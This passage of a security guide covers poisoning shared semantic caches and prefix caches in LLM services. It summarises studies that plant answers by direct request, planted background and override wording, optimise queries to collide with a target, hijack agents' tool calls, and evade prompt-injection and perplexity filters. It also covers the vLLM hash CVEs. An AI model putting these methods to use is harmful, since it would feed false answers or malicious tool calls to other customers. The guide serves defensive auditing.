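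The third test matters because a cached "Your refund is on its way" could reach another customer when no refund has been issued. The check depends on the question. For returns, the harness can compare the number of days with the shop's policy. If the harness has no check for a question, it shouldn't store the answer.

The rule requires the harness to store the answer under the original request, because the retry request may contain the failed exchange, which no other customer would send. In an exact-match cache, storing the answer this way also overwrites an earlier bad answer from the same model and configuration. In a semantic cache, the harness may have to delete the old entry separately.

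For this rule to work, a team that caches at a gateway has to turn off the gateway's automatic writes. Otherwise the gateway will store "60 days" before `passes_check` runs.

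## Assessing how easily a shared semantic cache can be poisoned

The rule above keeps the results of failed attempts out of the cache, but it doesn't block a planted answer, which comes from a successful attempt. Wu, Wang and colleagues succeeded in 76% to 98% of their attempts to plant text answers in GPTCache and in the caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba. Two later teams repeated the attack with other embedding models. One succeeded about as often, but the other succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten, so operators have to test their own caches to know their risk.

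### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and read the answers, but can't see what the cache holds or edit it directly. They can open several accounts, so per-account rate limits give little protection. They can't predict what a particular person will ask, so they pick a question many people are likely to ask, for example from a list of trending searches.

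Wu and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker doesn't know the embedding model or the similarity threshold. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker knows both, which is realistic if a service runs a public embedding model with standard settings. They can then try out wordings on their own computer first. The attacker can't see inside the language model in either setting. The cloud tests were all black-box.

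The planted answer can be a false fact, an advertisement, an attack on someone's reputation, a link to a harmful site, or a refusal. Planted refusals are easy to miss in an audit because they look the same as real refusals that the cache stored by accident.

### Four conditions for success

All four of these have to hold:

1. The model gives the answer the attacker wants.
2. The planted query is similar enough to the target question.
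3. No other entry gets in the way.
4. The planted entry is still in the cache when customers ask.

The first condition doesn't require a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model break its safety rules. The attacker writes the whole query, whereas in an indirect prompt injection they control only part of the input, such as a courier's note, and have to override the rest. Asking a model to introduce a particular café is an ordinary request, and the reply does no harm until the cache gives it to someone who asked which cafés are worth visiting. However, a shop's agent has standing instructions that the attacker can't change, and strict ones might make it refuse more often than the models in these tests did.

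Wu and colleagues compared three wordings. They also ran the black-box queries through three public prompt-injection detectors and counted a query as detected if at least two flagged it.

| Wording | What the attacker adds to the target question | Caught by the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A short instruction to mention the chosen answer | 34% |
| Planted background | A passage of 50 to 100 words that presents the false answer as fact | 0% |
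| Override | An instruction to ignore the question and give the chosen answer | 95% |

Only the override looks like an attack, so a filter that searches for injection patterns misses most of the other two.

To meet the second condition, the black-box attacker includes the target question word for word in the planted query, so the added text moves the embedding only a little. The average similarity to the target was 0.87, and planted background usually scored lowest because it adds the most text. In the white-box setting, a program altered the wording to raise the similarity, which reached 0.94. *Key collisions* take this optimisation further, and *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) warns that answers hijacked this way can cause further errors in agents.

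Other users' entries can interfere with the attack in two ways. If the cache already holds an entry close to the planted query, it answers the attacker from that entry and stores nothing new. Even if the planted entry is stored, the cache keeps serving an older one if that is closer to what customers ask. The attacker can detect both problems from the replies, then wait for the older entry to disappear or push it out with a flood of unrelated queries.

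The fourth condition is the easiest to restore, since an attacker whose entry has expired can send the planted query again.

### Vendor defaults and the researchers' own settings

Wu and colleagues made 500 attempts per setting, drawing each target question from TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) or MS MARCO (real Bing searches). They filled the cache with 1,000 other randomly chosen questions and planted a short wrong answer. A language model judged whether the reply to the target question had the planted meaning, and it agreed with a human check in 148 of 150 cases. The cloud tests ran on the researchers' own deployments, so they show how the products behave, but not that anyone has poisoned a live service.

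The paper describes the settings as default or recommended, but some were the researchers' choice:

| System | Similarity threshold | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 0.80, the default | Until 1,000 newer entries push them out, the default |
| AWS | 0.75, which the paper calls the default | 10 seconds, chosen by the researchers |
| Azure | 0.80, which the paper gives as Azure's own setting | 10 seconds, chosen by the researchers |
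| Alibaba | 0.80, chosen by the researchers | 10 seconds, which the paper calls the default |

The last figure is probably a misreading. Alibaba's cache is a plugin for the Higress gateway, and its entries never expire by default, according to the plugin's reference page, *AI 缓存* ("AI cache"). The 10,000 milliseconds on that page are a timeout for reaching the database and the other services the plugin depends on. A shop that keeps this default would continue serving a planted answer until someone deleted it.

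The systems also used different language models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPTCache and AWS, GPT-4.1 on Azure and Qwen-Plus on Alibaba. Differences in results between two clouds may therefore come from the model rather than the cache, and newer models may respond differently to all three wordings.

### Results by wording

These are the success rates for text answers, in per cent:

| Wording | AWS | Azure | Alibaba | GPTCache, black-box | GPTCache, white-box |
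|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79 | 85 | 92 | 84 | 86 |
| Planted background | 76 | 90 | 77 | 78 | 87 |
| Override | 87 | 91 | 93 | 94 | 98 |

With 500 attempts, each rate is uncertain by up to 4 points either way. Averaged over the four black-box columns, the override succeeded in 91% of attempts, the direct request in 85% and planted background in 80%. The override is the only wording that detectors reliably catch, and an attacker who uses the direct request instead loses about 6 points. Knowing the embedding model raised the success rate on GPTCache by 2 to 9 points. The attack also planted a brand's logo in cached images in 78% of black-box and 84% of white-box attempts.

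Wu and colleagues found cases where each condition failed, except the fourth, which this test didn't cover. They don't report how often each one failed, so we can't tell whether a less compliant model or a stricter threshold would have prevented more of the successful attacks.

A planted answer can also reach customers who rephrase the target question. In a test of 20 targets on GPTCache, a model wrote 20 rephrasings of each. On average, 95.7% of the rephrasings returned the planted answer in the black-box setting and 70.0% in the white-box setting. The black-box rate was higher, even though that attacker knows less, because optimising a query for one exact wording makes it match other wordings less well. Both rates probably cover only targets that were already poisoned, since 95.7% is higher than any black-box success rate in the table.

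### Two repetitions with other embedding models

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the black-box attack with the embedding model e5 and a threshold of 0.90. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the embedding model BGE and a threshold of 0.80. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that succeeded. For *LaCache*, this is the product of two rates the paper reports separately: how often the model gave the planted answer, and how often the resulting entry then matched the target.

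| Test | Direct request | Planted background | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPTCache, black-box | 84 | 78 | 94 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 52 | 90 | 99 |
| Liang and colleagues, plain wording | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Liang and colleagues, optimised wording | 30 | 22 | 69 |

In the plain version of Liang and colleagues' attack, the model gave the planted answer to 33% of direct requests, 36% of queries with planted background and 76% of overrides. Only 9% to 17% of the resulting entries then matched the target question. After a program added an optimised 20-token opening, 91% to 97% matched. The main obstacle for direct requests and planted background was then getting the model to give the planted answer.

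The length of the planted answers may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues asked for wrong answers of one to three words if possible and ten at most. The examples that Liang and colleagues print are whole sentences, which probably move the embedding further from the target question. If so, a false date or web address would be easier to plant than a paragraph of false advice.

How strict a threshold is also depends on the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues also tried planted queries no longer than a normal question. At the same threshold of 0.90, 99.3% of these passed with the embedding model GTE, 96.4% with e5 and 67.3% with MiniLM.

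Neither repetition put competing entries in the cache, so both leave out the third condition. A low success rate is also limited reassurance, because an attacker can easily make many attempts and see which ones worked. At 6% per attempt, someone who tries 20 unrelated questions has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of poisoning at least one.

### What the similarity threshold can and can't do

As Wu and colleagues raised GPTCache's similarity threshold, the attack's success rate hardly changed until about 0.95 and then fell sharply. This is hard to reconcile with their similarity scores. For MS MARCO questions, black-box queries averaged between 0.82 and 0.93 on the model that makes GPTCache's final comparison, so a threshold of 0.90 should already have excluded many of them. They don't report which wording they used for this test. Zhang and colleagues' results at 0.90 do support the broader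 point that raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 may not stop the attack. A threshold above 0.95 would stop more of it, but it would also keep the cache from answering many customers whose questions the stored answer fits.

The documented thresholds use different scales:

| Software | Threshold | When the cache serves a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 0.80 by default | The score reaches the threshold |
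| vLLM Semantic Router | 0.80 in the sample configuration | The score is above the threshold |
| Alibaba Cloud's gateway | 0.80 or 0.90 recommended | A higher threshold requires a closer match |
| Higress plugin | 1,000 by default, 0.12 in the set-up guide | The score is below the threshold, by default |
| Azure API Management | No default, 0.05 in an example | Probably when the score is below the threshold |

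The second row comes from vLLM Semantic Router's *内存语义缓存 (In-Memory Semantic Cache)* and the third from Alibaba Cloud. Common similarity and distance scores stay far below the Higress default of 1,000, so a team that keeps it would, by the documented rule, serve the nearest stored answer to almost any question. Higress' set-up guide, *Semantic Caching* (2025), uses 0.12 with a cosine measure. That value makes sense if the database reports distance (1 minus similarity), in which case stored answers need a similarity above 0.88.

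Microsoft describes the required threshold in Azure API Management as a similarity score, but its example sets it to 0.05. If that were a minimum similarity, almost any query would match a cached one. Wu and colleagues took their Azure settings from the guide to a different product, the database Cosmos DB, so their threshold of 0.80 doesn't apply to API Management. An auditor can check the direction of any threshold by sending two unrelated questions in a row, and if the second gets the first one's answer, the setting is wrong.

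No similarity threshold can prevent poisoning if the cache key leaves out the part of the conversation where the attacker steers the model. Zhang and colleagues note that some services compute the key from only the last message, as Higress does by default. An attacker could then steer the model in an earlier message and finish with the plain target question. The resulting key would be identical to that of a customer who asks the same question, so their similarity would be 1. None of the three studies tested this attack, but it follows from how these services compute the key.

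### Competing entries and turnover

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded less often when the cached questions were more similar to the target, and its success rate fell faster from a similarity of about 0.8. Varying the number of cached questions from none to 5,000 made little difference. Their main results come from caches filled with random questions, few of which would have resembled the target. A shop's cache contains more questions that resemble each other, because most customers ask about orders, returns and refunds. The published rates therefore probably overstate the risk to a popular question that already has a good answer in the cache.

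That protection ends when the good entry expires or the cache evicts it. The next question on the topic creates a new entry, and that question may come from the attacker. New topics have no protection because no entry exists yet. If the shop recalls a product, hundreds of customers will ask about it within hours, and an attacker who asks first could create the entry used to answer them.

Fast turnover similarly both helps and hinders an attacker. Heavy traffic removes planted entries from a small cache sooner, but it also removes the good entries that were blocking them. Wu and colleagues argue that a planted entry that survives only occasionally can still mislead many people over time.

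### How this differs from a poisoned document

Many agents look up documents and give them to the model along with the question. If an attacker plants a false document, the model reads it alongside the question, and often alongside correct documents, and may disregard it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a semantic cache returns the stored answer directly to the user, without the model checking it first.

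The model processes the attacker's query once, when the attacker plants the answer. The request looks harmless then because the user wants exactly this reply, and the model has no information about who will read it later. A cache hit bypasses the model, so instructions such as "never send customers to outside websites" have no effect, and an output filter protects the customer only if it runs after the cache. Wu and colleagues propose a check at that stage that measures how naturally the stored answer follows from the customer's question.

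The check in the shop's write rule can fail for the same reason, because it compares the answer with the request that produced it, and a planted answer fits the attacker's request. The check works only if it compares the answer with facts the attacker can't influence, such as the shop's returns policy or a list of its real web addresses.

### An exposure audit for the shop

Five questions cover most of what determines the risk:

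| Question | What to find out | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Whose queries create entries | Anyone with a free account |
| Who can read? | Which users share entries | Every customer |
| How close must a match be? | The threshold, its direction, and which text goes into the key | 0.80, a value that the attack has beaten on several systems |
| What is the traffic like? | How often customers ask, whether a good answer is already stored, and how long entries last | Steady for refunds, sudden for recalls and outages |
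| What can a hit trigger? | Whether entries hold answers, code, database queries or tool calls | Text, which can include links |

Auditors should check who can write to the cache and what each reply reveals. *Semantic Cache*, the documentation for Traefik, another gateway, describes a `readOnly` setting that still sends queries that miss the cache to the model but creates no entry for them. Traefik also adds headers that show whether the cache answered and how close the match was, and Higress by default gives cached replies the ID `ai-cache.hit`. These details help an auditor, but they would also help an attacker refine a planted query, so the shop should remove them before a reply reaches the customer.

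Partitioning the cache protects customers only if it separates them from the attacker. Microsoft's example partitions by subscription ID, so if the shop sends all its customers' requests under one subscription, they still share one partition. It also helps to check whether semantic matching is on, since it is the default in Higress but not in Apache APISIX's *ai-cache*.

Semantic caches can store agent actions, program code and SQL (the language of database queries). A poisoned code or SQL entry could add a hidden flaw to a program, or leak and change data. Wu and colleagues tested only text and images, so these outcomes are inferred from the design. Higress has a setting for locating tool calls in a response, which suggests that auditors should check for them there. Suppose the shop caches each model response at a gateway and has the refund tool. A planted entry could contain a refund call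 with the attacker's account number, which another customer's question would trigger. The permission check has to run after the cache and compare the call with the order of the customer who is asking.

To measure the remaining risk, the team can attack a copy of its own system with a harmless marker:

1. Set up a separate deployment with the production settings, and fill its cache with a sample of real questions, without personal data.
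2. From one test account, ask common questions in ways that should lead the agent to include an invented product code in its answer.
3. From a second account, ask each question plainly and in several other wordings.
4. Record how often the agent included the code, how often the cache then stored the answer, and how often the second account received it.
5. Repeat the test with an empty cache, which stands for a new topic.

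Each rate in step 4 should count only the attempts that passed the previous stage. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall success rate, and the stage with the lowest rate is the biggest obstacle. In Liang and colleagues' plain version, that obstacle was matching the target question, and optimised wording removed it. A team that relies on matching alone should therefore include optimised queries in its test. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

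The number of customers that one planted entry reaches is roughly

questions per hour on the topic × share that match the entry × hours the entry survives.

If 40 customers an hour ask about refunds, 90% of their questions match and entries last an hour, one poisoned entry reaches 36 customers. If entries never expire, it reaches 864 a day. Even one hit is too many for a cache that can trigger refunds, so the shop should take tool calls out of the shared cache before adjusting the similarity threshold.

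## Checking whether different requests can share a cache key

A planted answer reaches a customer only if the attacker's request and the customer's match the same cache entry. Ordinary requests can also match the wrong entry by accident. For example, a cache could match "Where is order 48213?" with "Where is order 48214?", which differ by one digit but need different answers. Both kinds of match are *key collisions*, and how easily they occur depends on how the cache computes its keys.

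### Opposite requirements for keys

An exact-match cache needs a hash function with the *avalanche effect*, which means that any change to the input changes the output unpredictably. In a strict version, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of 50%. The two order questions then get unrelated keys. Collisions exist because there are more possible requests than keys, but with a strong hash nobody can find one in practice. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that finding any colliding pair for SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, takes about 2^128 computations.

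A semantic cache needs *locality*, meaning that requests with similar meanings get nearby keys. "How do I get a refund?" and "Can I have my money back?" should match the same entry, or the cache will save little. But an embedding model that places these two close together may well place the two order questions close together too.

### Does locality make collisions unavoidable?

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat a semantic key as a *fuzzy hash*, which gives similar inputs the same or nearly the same output. They argue that this property, called locality, conflicts with resistance to collisions. An attacker can exploit it to bring a harmful request's key close enough to a customer's to match. They conclude that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable, and that looser matching produces more hits but also more collisions.

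They support the argument with a lower bound on wrong hits. Let f be the share of all queries that a stored answer fits, and h the share for which the cache serves it. Correct hits can't make up more than f of all queries, so wrong hits make up at least h − f, and

Pr(wrong answer | hit) ≥ (h − f)/h = 1 − f/h.

Suppose the shop's refund answer fits 2% of all questions. If the cache serves it for 5%, at least 60% of those hits are wrong. If the cache serves it for 1.5%, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, though all of those hits could still be wrong. The bound holds for any cache and doesn't involve embeddings or an attacker, so it doesn't prove the conflict.

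Work in cryptography shows that locality alone doesn't make collisions easy to find. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs short hashes that reveal whether two bit strings differ in at least t positions. Even an attacker who knows the hash function has only a negligible chance of finding two strings for which the comparison is wrong, if a well-studied lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

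This result doesn't make semantic caches safe, because whether two requests need the same answer has no exact definition, unlike the number of differing bits. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) extends the approach to $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between matching numbers. It leaves Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is closer to what embeddings use, to future work. Even a perfect hash for Euclidean distance wouldn't stop the attack, because the embedding model gives the attacker's and customer's requests similar embeddings although they need different answers.

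The conflict therefore applies to keys computed from current embeddings, and it limits only the key, not the whole cache. The cache can still use a local key and add a second test, such as an exact match on the order number. Liang and colleagues, for example, also compare the first words of the answer.

### The CacheAttack experiments

To test the weakness, Zhang, Liu and colleagues built *CacheAttack*. It starts with a request that makes the model give the attacker's answer, then automatically adds text until the request's embedding is close to that of a customer's question. Unlike the black-box prompts of Wu, Wang and colleagues, the request doesn't have to contain that question.

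CacheAttack has two variants. CacheAttack-1 tests each candidate on the target service, using response times to tell cache hits from misses. This method is slow because each trial entry has to expire before the next test, and it also produces traffic that is easy to notice. CacheAttack-2 screens candidates on the attacker's own computer with a public embedding model and sends only promising ones to the target.

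The main test used 50 ordinary questions and a collection of 4,185 malicious instructions. It covered two kinds of cache:

- The answer cache was GPTCache with a threshold of 0.80.
- The model-state cache was a reimplementation of SemShareKV, a *semantic key-value cache*. It reuses a model's intermediate values for prompts that are similar, whereas a prefix cache requires identical text. It cuts the embedding space with random planes, and prompts on the same side of every plane share a key.

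The table shows how often the customer's question hit the planted entry and how often the response then followed the attacker's instruction, both as percentages.

| Cache and outcome | No attack | Simpler search (genetic algorithm) | CacheAttack-1 | CacheAttack-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cache, hit | 0.0 | 36.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| Answer cache, hijacked | 0.0 | 33.7 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Model-state cache, hit | 0.0 | 34.0 | 85.8 | 80.4 |
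| Model-state cache, hijacked | 0.0 | 31.5 | 83.0 | 77.0 |

The 86% hit rate in the paper's abstract is the average of CacheAttack-1's results on the two caches. CacheAttack-1 also reached hit rates of 80.6% on Amazon's Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure API Management, but the paper doesn't report how many of those responses were hijacked.

These rates measure success over a search of up to 1,000 steps, not the chance that a single request succeeds. The number of trials is unclear. Some hit rates aren't multiples of 2%, as they would be if each of the 50 questions had been tried once, so the researchers must have tried at least some questions more than once.

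CacheAttack-2's hit rate changed little with the language model, staying between 81.0% and 84.6% across five models. This is expected, because the language model plays no part in matching. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reduced the hit rate only gradually.

### Transfer between embedding models

An operator might hope to stop the attack by keeping the embedding model secret. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this by optimising requests on one model and attacking a cache that used another. These are the hit rates in per cent:

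| Cache's model | Attacker uses MiniLM | Attacker uses GTE | Attacker uses E5 | Attacker uses BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| GTE | 78.6 | 92.1 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| E5 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 52.6 | 81.7 | 93.1 |

The models fall into two pairs. Requests transferred in 79% to 87% of cases within a pair and in 50% to 60% between pairs. The main test used BGE for the attacker and E5 for the cache, the combination with the best transfer. The headline 86% is therefore close to a best case for an attacker who doesn't know the model, but about half of the attacks would still work if the cache used a secret model unrelated to the attacker's. The BGE–E5 combination scored 83.1% in the main test and 86.9% here, so differences of a few points mean little.

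### Effects on an agent's tools and answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also let the cache store tool calls and their results. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right tool, and tried to replace the correct call with a malicious command.

| Cache | Hit rate | Correct tool, no attack | Correct tool, attack | Correct answer, no attack | Correct answer, attack |
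|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and tool calls | 90.6% | 93.2% | 8.7% | 87.0% | 3.2% |
| Model states | 87.1% | 93.2% | 13.1% | 87.0% | 7.9% |

The paper defines its figure for tool use under attack as the share of runs that used the attacker's tool, but 8.7% makes sense only as the share that used the correct tool. In the first row, 9.4% of requests missed the cache. If the agent chose correctly in 93.2% of those, it would be right in 8.8% of all cases, which nearly matches the reported 8.7%. The agent's ability to choose the right tool therefore affected the result only when the cache missed.

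In a separate case study, a trading agent received a harmless question about market news. The question matched a planted cache entry, and the agent sold 5,000 shares from the user's account.

### Four rules for cache keys

Wu, Ying and colleagues studied the software that serves models. Their formula k = H(S(d, m), id) covers the computation of a key. To answer a request, the cache then looks for a match k′ among its stored keys and returns the value saved under k′. From these steps they derive four rules:

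| Rule | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound serialisation | If S turns two inputs into the same string, the inputs must be equivalent | An image key that leaves out width and height |
| Separate namespaces | Different users or groups must get different keys | A shared cache that leaves out id |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Different strings must get different keys, except with negligible probability | A fast hash that wasn't designed for security |
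| Safe retrieval | The cache may return a value only if the match satisfies the other rules | A hit based on similarity alone |

Even with a strong hash, different requests can share a key if they serialise to the same string. Suppose the shop joins customer and order numbers without a separator. Customer 12 asking about order 345 and customer 123 asking about order 45 both produce "12345", so every hash function gives them the same key. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) describes a similar case in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. vLLM hashed only an image's pixels, so a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image with the same sequence of pixel bytes got the same hash.

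The rules are a workable specification for exact-match caches, but the last one permits similarity matches in semantic caches without giving a test of whether two similar requests need the same answer. The rules also don't list everything that d and m must include, so a key can be sound for the text it covers and still omit the standing instructions that shaped the answer.

### System-prompt collisions in vLLM

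vLLM's prefix cache splits the input into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes each block's key from its tokens and the previous block's key. If an attacker's text gets the same key as a service's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the model can continue from the attacker's text even though the request still contains the system prompt.

This was possible because vLLM used Python's built-in hash, which is not collision-resistant. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, Python 3.12 also made one of the hash's inputs a predictable constant.

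Wu, Ying and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of vLLM 0.6.4, with a small Qwen model and the published system prompt of the chatbot Grok. They did not attack Grok itself. They found a collision in about 30 minutes on two CPU cores, for about $0.05, and every later request with that prompt then hit the planted entry.

The attacker has to know the system prompt and create the entry before the service does. Constant use normally keeps the genuine entry in the cache. But several chat services put the date in their system prompt, so the key changes every day and the attacker has another chance to create the entry first.

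In a survey by Wu, Ying and colleagues, five of the seven serving programs with a prefix cache were vulnerable to such collisions. SGLang was not, because its prefix cache compares the tokens themselves instead of their hashes. Unlike collisions between embeddings, these are implementation faults that a better hash or a direct comparison fixes.

### Poisoned hits in GPTCache

Wu, Ying and colleagues also poisoned GPTCache, using prompts rather than optimised text. They imitated a customer-service system and tried to steer customers who asked to cancel a subscription towards a competitor. They had a model write up to 850 variations of the question, each with a malicious ending, and tested the attack on 100 real cancellation requests.

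The paper's introduction reports a poisoned-hit rate of 75% at the default threshold of 0.80, but its detailed results show an average of 66% across cache sizes and a maximum of 72% once the cache held more than 500 planted entries. Writing 500 entries cost about $0.75. The cache never held planted and genuine entries together, so these rates don't account for competition from genuine entries.

Poisoned hits fell sharply at thresholds above 0.75, but in the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, the threshold had little effect below about 0.95. One likely reason is that their prompts included the target question word for word, whereas here a model had written new versions. Operators therefore can't take a safe threshold from either study.

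### How retrieved documents bring keys closer

Many agents add retrieved documents to a question before sending it to the model. If the cache computes its key from the combined text, two different questions with the same documents can look alike to the cache. In the shop, a question about returning a coat and one about returning a sale item might both arrive with the same two pages of policy, which would make up most of the text used to compute each key.

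Wu, Ying and colleagues added the three most relevant customer-service dialogues to each query. The average similarity between queries rose from about 0.77 to 0.83, enough to cross a threshold of 0.80. With these dialogues, 100 planted queries worked about as well as 500 had without them. However, the researchers also lowered the threshold to 0.60 for this test, which may explain much of the gain because the average similarity was already about 0.77 without the dialogues.

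The documents also gave some protection, since only 92% of the poisoned hits now contained a malicious answer. The researchers attribute this to correct information in the retrieved dialogues. A safer design computes the embedding from the question alone and requires an exact match on the documents' identifiers and versions.

### Fixes and published CVE records

vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy confirmed the reported faults. By the time the paper appeared, vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix had adopted fixes. GPTCache's fix is an optional check in which a model reviews each cache hit, so its keys are as local as before.

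Wu, Ying and colleagues mention three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, but don't list them. The first three rows below are inferred matches for the faults they describe. The other two rows are later records of similar faults.

| CVE number | Software | Fault | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-25183 | vLLM | Predictable hash in the prefix cache | 0.7.2 |
| CVE-2025-1953 | AIBrix | Predictable hash in the prefix cache | 0.3.0 |
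| CVE-2025-46722 | vLLM | Image hash without dimensions or colour mode | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-10775 | SGLang | Weak key for images and other media | Versions up to 0.5.11 affected |
| CVE-2026-10813 | LMCache | Hash reduced to 16 bits | 0.5.5 |

AIBrix runs models on clusters of machines. NVD's *CVE-2025-1953 Detail* (2025) attributes the fault in AIBrix to values that weren't random enough. kexinoh's original report, *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse* (2025), proposed starting the hash from a secret value shared by all machines in a cluster.

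vLLM made its changes in stages. It first added an unpredictable starting value, and vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* then offered SHA-256 as an option from version 0.8.3, at a cost of about 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. SHA-256 became the default only in version 0.11, according to the current edition of the same guide. Positive Technologies' *CVE-2025-46722* lists versions 0.7.0 to 0.8.x as affected by the image fault, so a team that stopped at 0.7.2 after the prefix fix still had it.

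The later records show that a strong hash doesn't help if the software discards most of it. According to VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning*, SGLang computed SHA-256 for media but kept only 8 of its 32 bytes, and left out details such as the data's shape and type. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) concerns LMCache, which stores model states for programs such as vLLM. A 16-bit value has only 65,536 possibilities, so about 300 random values have an even chance of including a duplicate.

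Auditors who look only at severe flaws would miss the vLLM prefix fault, which OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) rates at 2.6 out of 10, and the SGLang fault, which OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) rates at 1.1. But a similar mistake in a login cache was critical. LiteLLM (2026) stored login details under the first 20 characters of a token, which are the same for all tokens signed with the same algorithm. If the operator had switched on an optional login method, an attacker could therefore forge a token that matched another user's entry.

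### Checks on the shop's cache keys

An auditor can find most fields missing from the cache key by sending a request, changing one thing and sending it again. If the change can affect the answer, the second request should miss the cache.

| Part of the key | What to look for | Test in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Full SHA-256 or another cryptographic hash, with no later step that shortens it | Read the code and settings, since a few requests won't reveal a weak hash |
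| Metadata | Every detail that affects the answer, with clear boundaries between fields | Change only the order number, then only the shape of an uploaded image |
| Tenant identifier | A value the harness takes from the login, never from the customer's text | Ask "Where is my last order?" from two accounts |
| System prompt | The full text or a hash of it | Change the return period from 30 to 60 days and ask about returns again |
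| Model version | The exact version that answered | Switch versions behind an unchanged name such as "latest" |

For vLLM, the setting to check is `--prefix-caching-hash-algo`. The two `xxhash` options are faster but not cryptographic, and vLLM warns against using them in multi-tenant systems without weighing the risk.

In a semantic cache, the question needs a separate test, using pairs that look alike but need different answers. A pair might be two questions that differ only in the order number, "can I return this?" and "can't I return this?", or the same request about a coat and about a sale item. If a pair shares a cache entry, an ordinary customer could cause the same collision by accident. If order numbers collide, the harness can extract the number and add it to the exact-match part of the key, or leave order questions out of the cache.

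## Checking a cached answer before serving it

A complete cache key prevents some wrong matches, such as an answer about another customer's order, but the cache can still return a bad answer when it matches two questions correctly. *Hit validity* means that the stored answer is correct and complete for the new query, including any conditions or instructions the query contains. Similarity doesn't measure this, because it compares the new query with the earlier query and ignores the stored answer. If a customer repeats the question that produced the shop's wrong "60 days" answer, the similarity is 1, but the hit is invalid.

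Most checks in this section run after the cache finds a match and before the customer sees the answer, but a few screen queries earlier. If a check rejects the match, the model answers the question as if the cache had missed. A *false rejection* occurs when a check rejects a valid match. The shop then makes an unnecessary model call, but the customer still gets an answer.

### Why one threshold can't separate valid from invalid hits

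Zhang, Yao and colleagues print these two hits from their tests:

| New query | Stored query | Similarity | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell? | What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945? | 0.974 | Invalid, because an attacker planted the year |
| Which English word, as found in a dictionary, is the longest? | Please tell me. what is the longest english word in the dictionary | 0.939 | Valid |

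A threshold of 0.93 serves both answers, 0.95 serves only the planted one, and 0.98 serves neither. No threshold serves only the valid one.

A separate similarity threshold for each entry would solve this case but not others. In the shop example, "Can I return a sale coat?" may score higher against the stored question "Can I return a coat?" than "Do you take back outerwear?" does. If the stored answer is correct for the outerwear question but not for the sale coat question, any threshold low enough to accept the outerwear question would also accept the sale coat question.

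A cleverer comparison of the same embeddings has limits too, because an embedding can't contain more information than the text it came from. Let X be the stored query, the new query and the stored answer, let Z be the embeddings of the two queries, and let Y record whether the hit is valid. Then

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z),

where I(Y; Z) measures how much Z reveals about Y, and the last term is what the texts reveal beyond the embeddings. If that term is positive, no matching algorithm can recover the missing information from the embeddings alone.

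Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the two embeddings and tested it on a type of attack absent from its training data. It blocked 61.5% of the cache hits that would have returned a planted answer. Adding an embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3%. The other checks get information missing from the embeddings by analyzing the texts or running a model again.

### Filters that read only the planted query

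Wu, Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of filter that screen each query before the model answers it. The first measures *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The second paraphrases the query and tests whether the new wording still matches the attacker's target question. The third takes a vote among three prompt-injection detectors that missed most planted queries in the earlier tests.

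They scored each filter by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged queries that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious queries that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows results for attackers who don't know the embedding model. A perfect filter scores 1. The last row is Wu and colleagues' own check, which also reads the stored answer.

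| Check | Direct request | Planted background | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the query | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Prompt-injection detectors | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity of the answer, given the query | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The three filters averaged 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50. The perplexity filter caught every planted query, but only about 22% of the queries it flagged were malicious. The other two worked well only against the override.

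*From Similarity to Vulnerability* proposes using query perplexity to keep suspicious entries out of the cache, but the attack it presents already searches for low-perplexity text. Liang and colleagues optimised planted queries in a similar way. Of the queries that had already produced the planted answer, 65% to 97% got past a perplexity filter and matched the target question, compared with 80% to 97% without the filter.

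### Reading the query and the stored answer together

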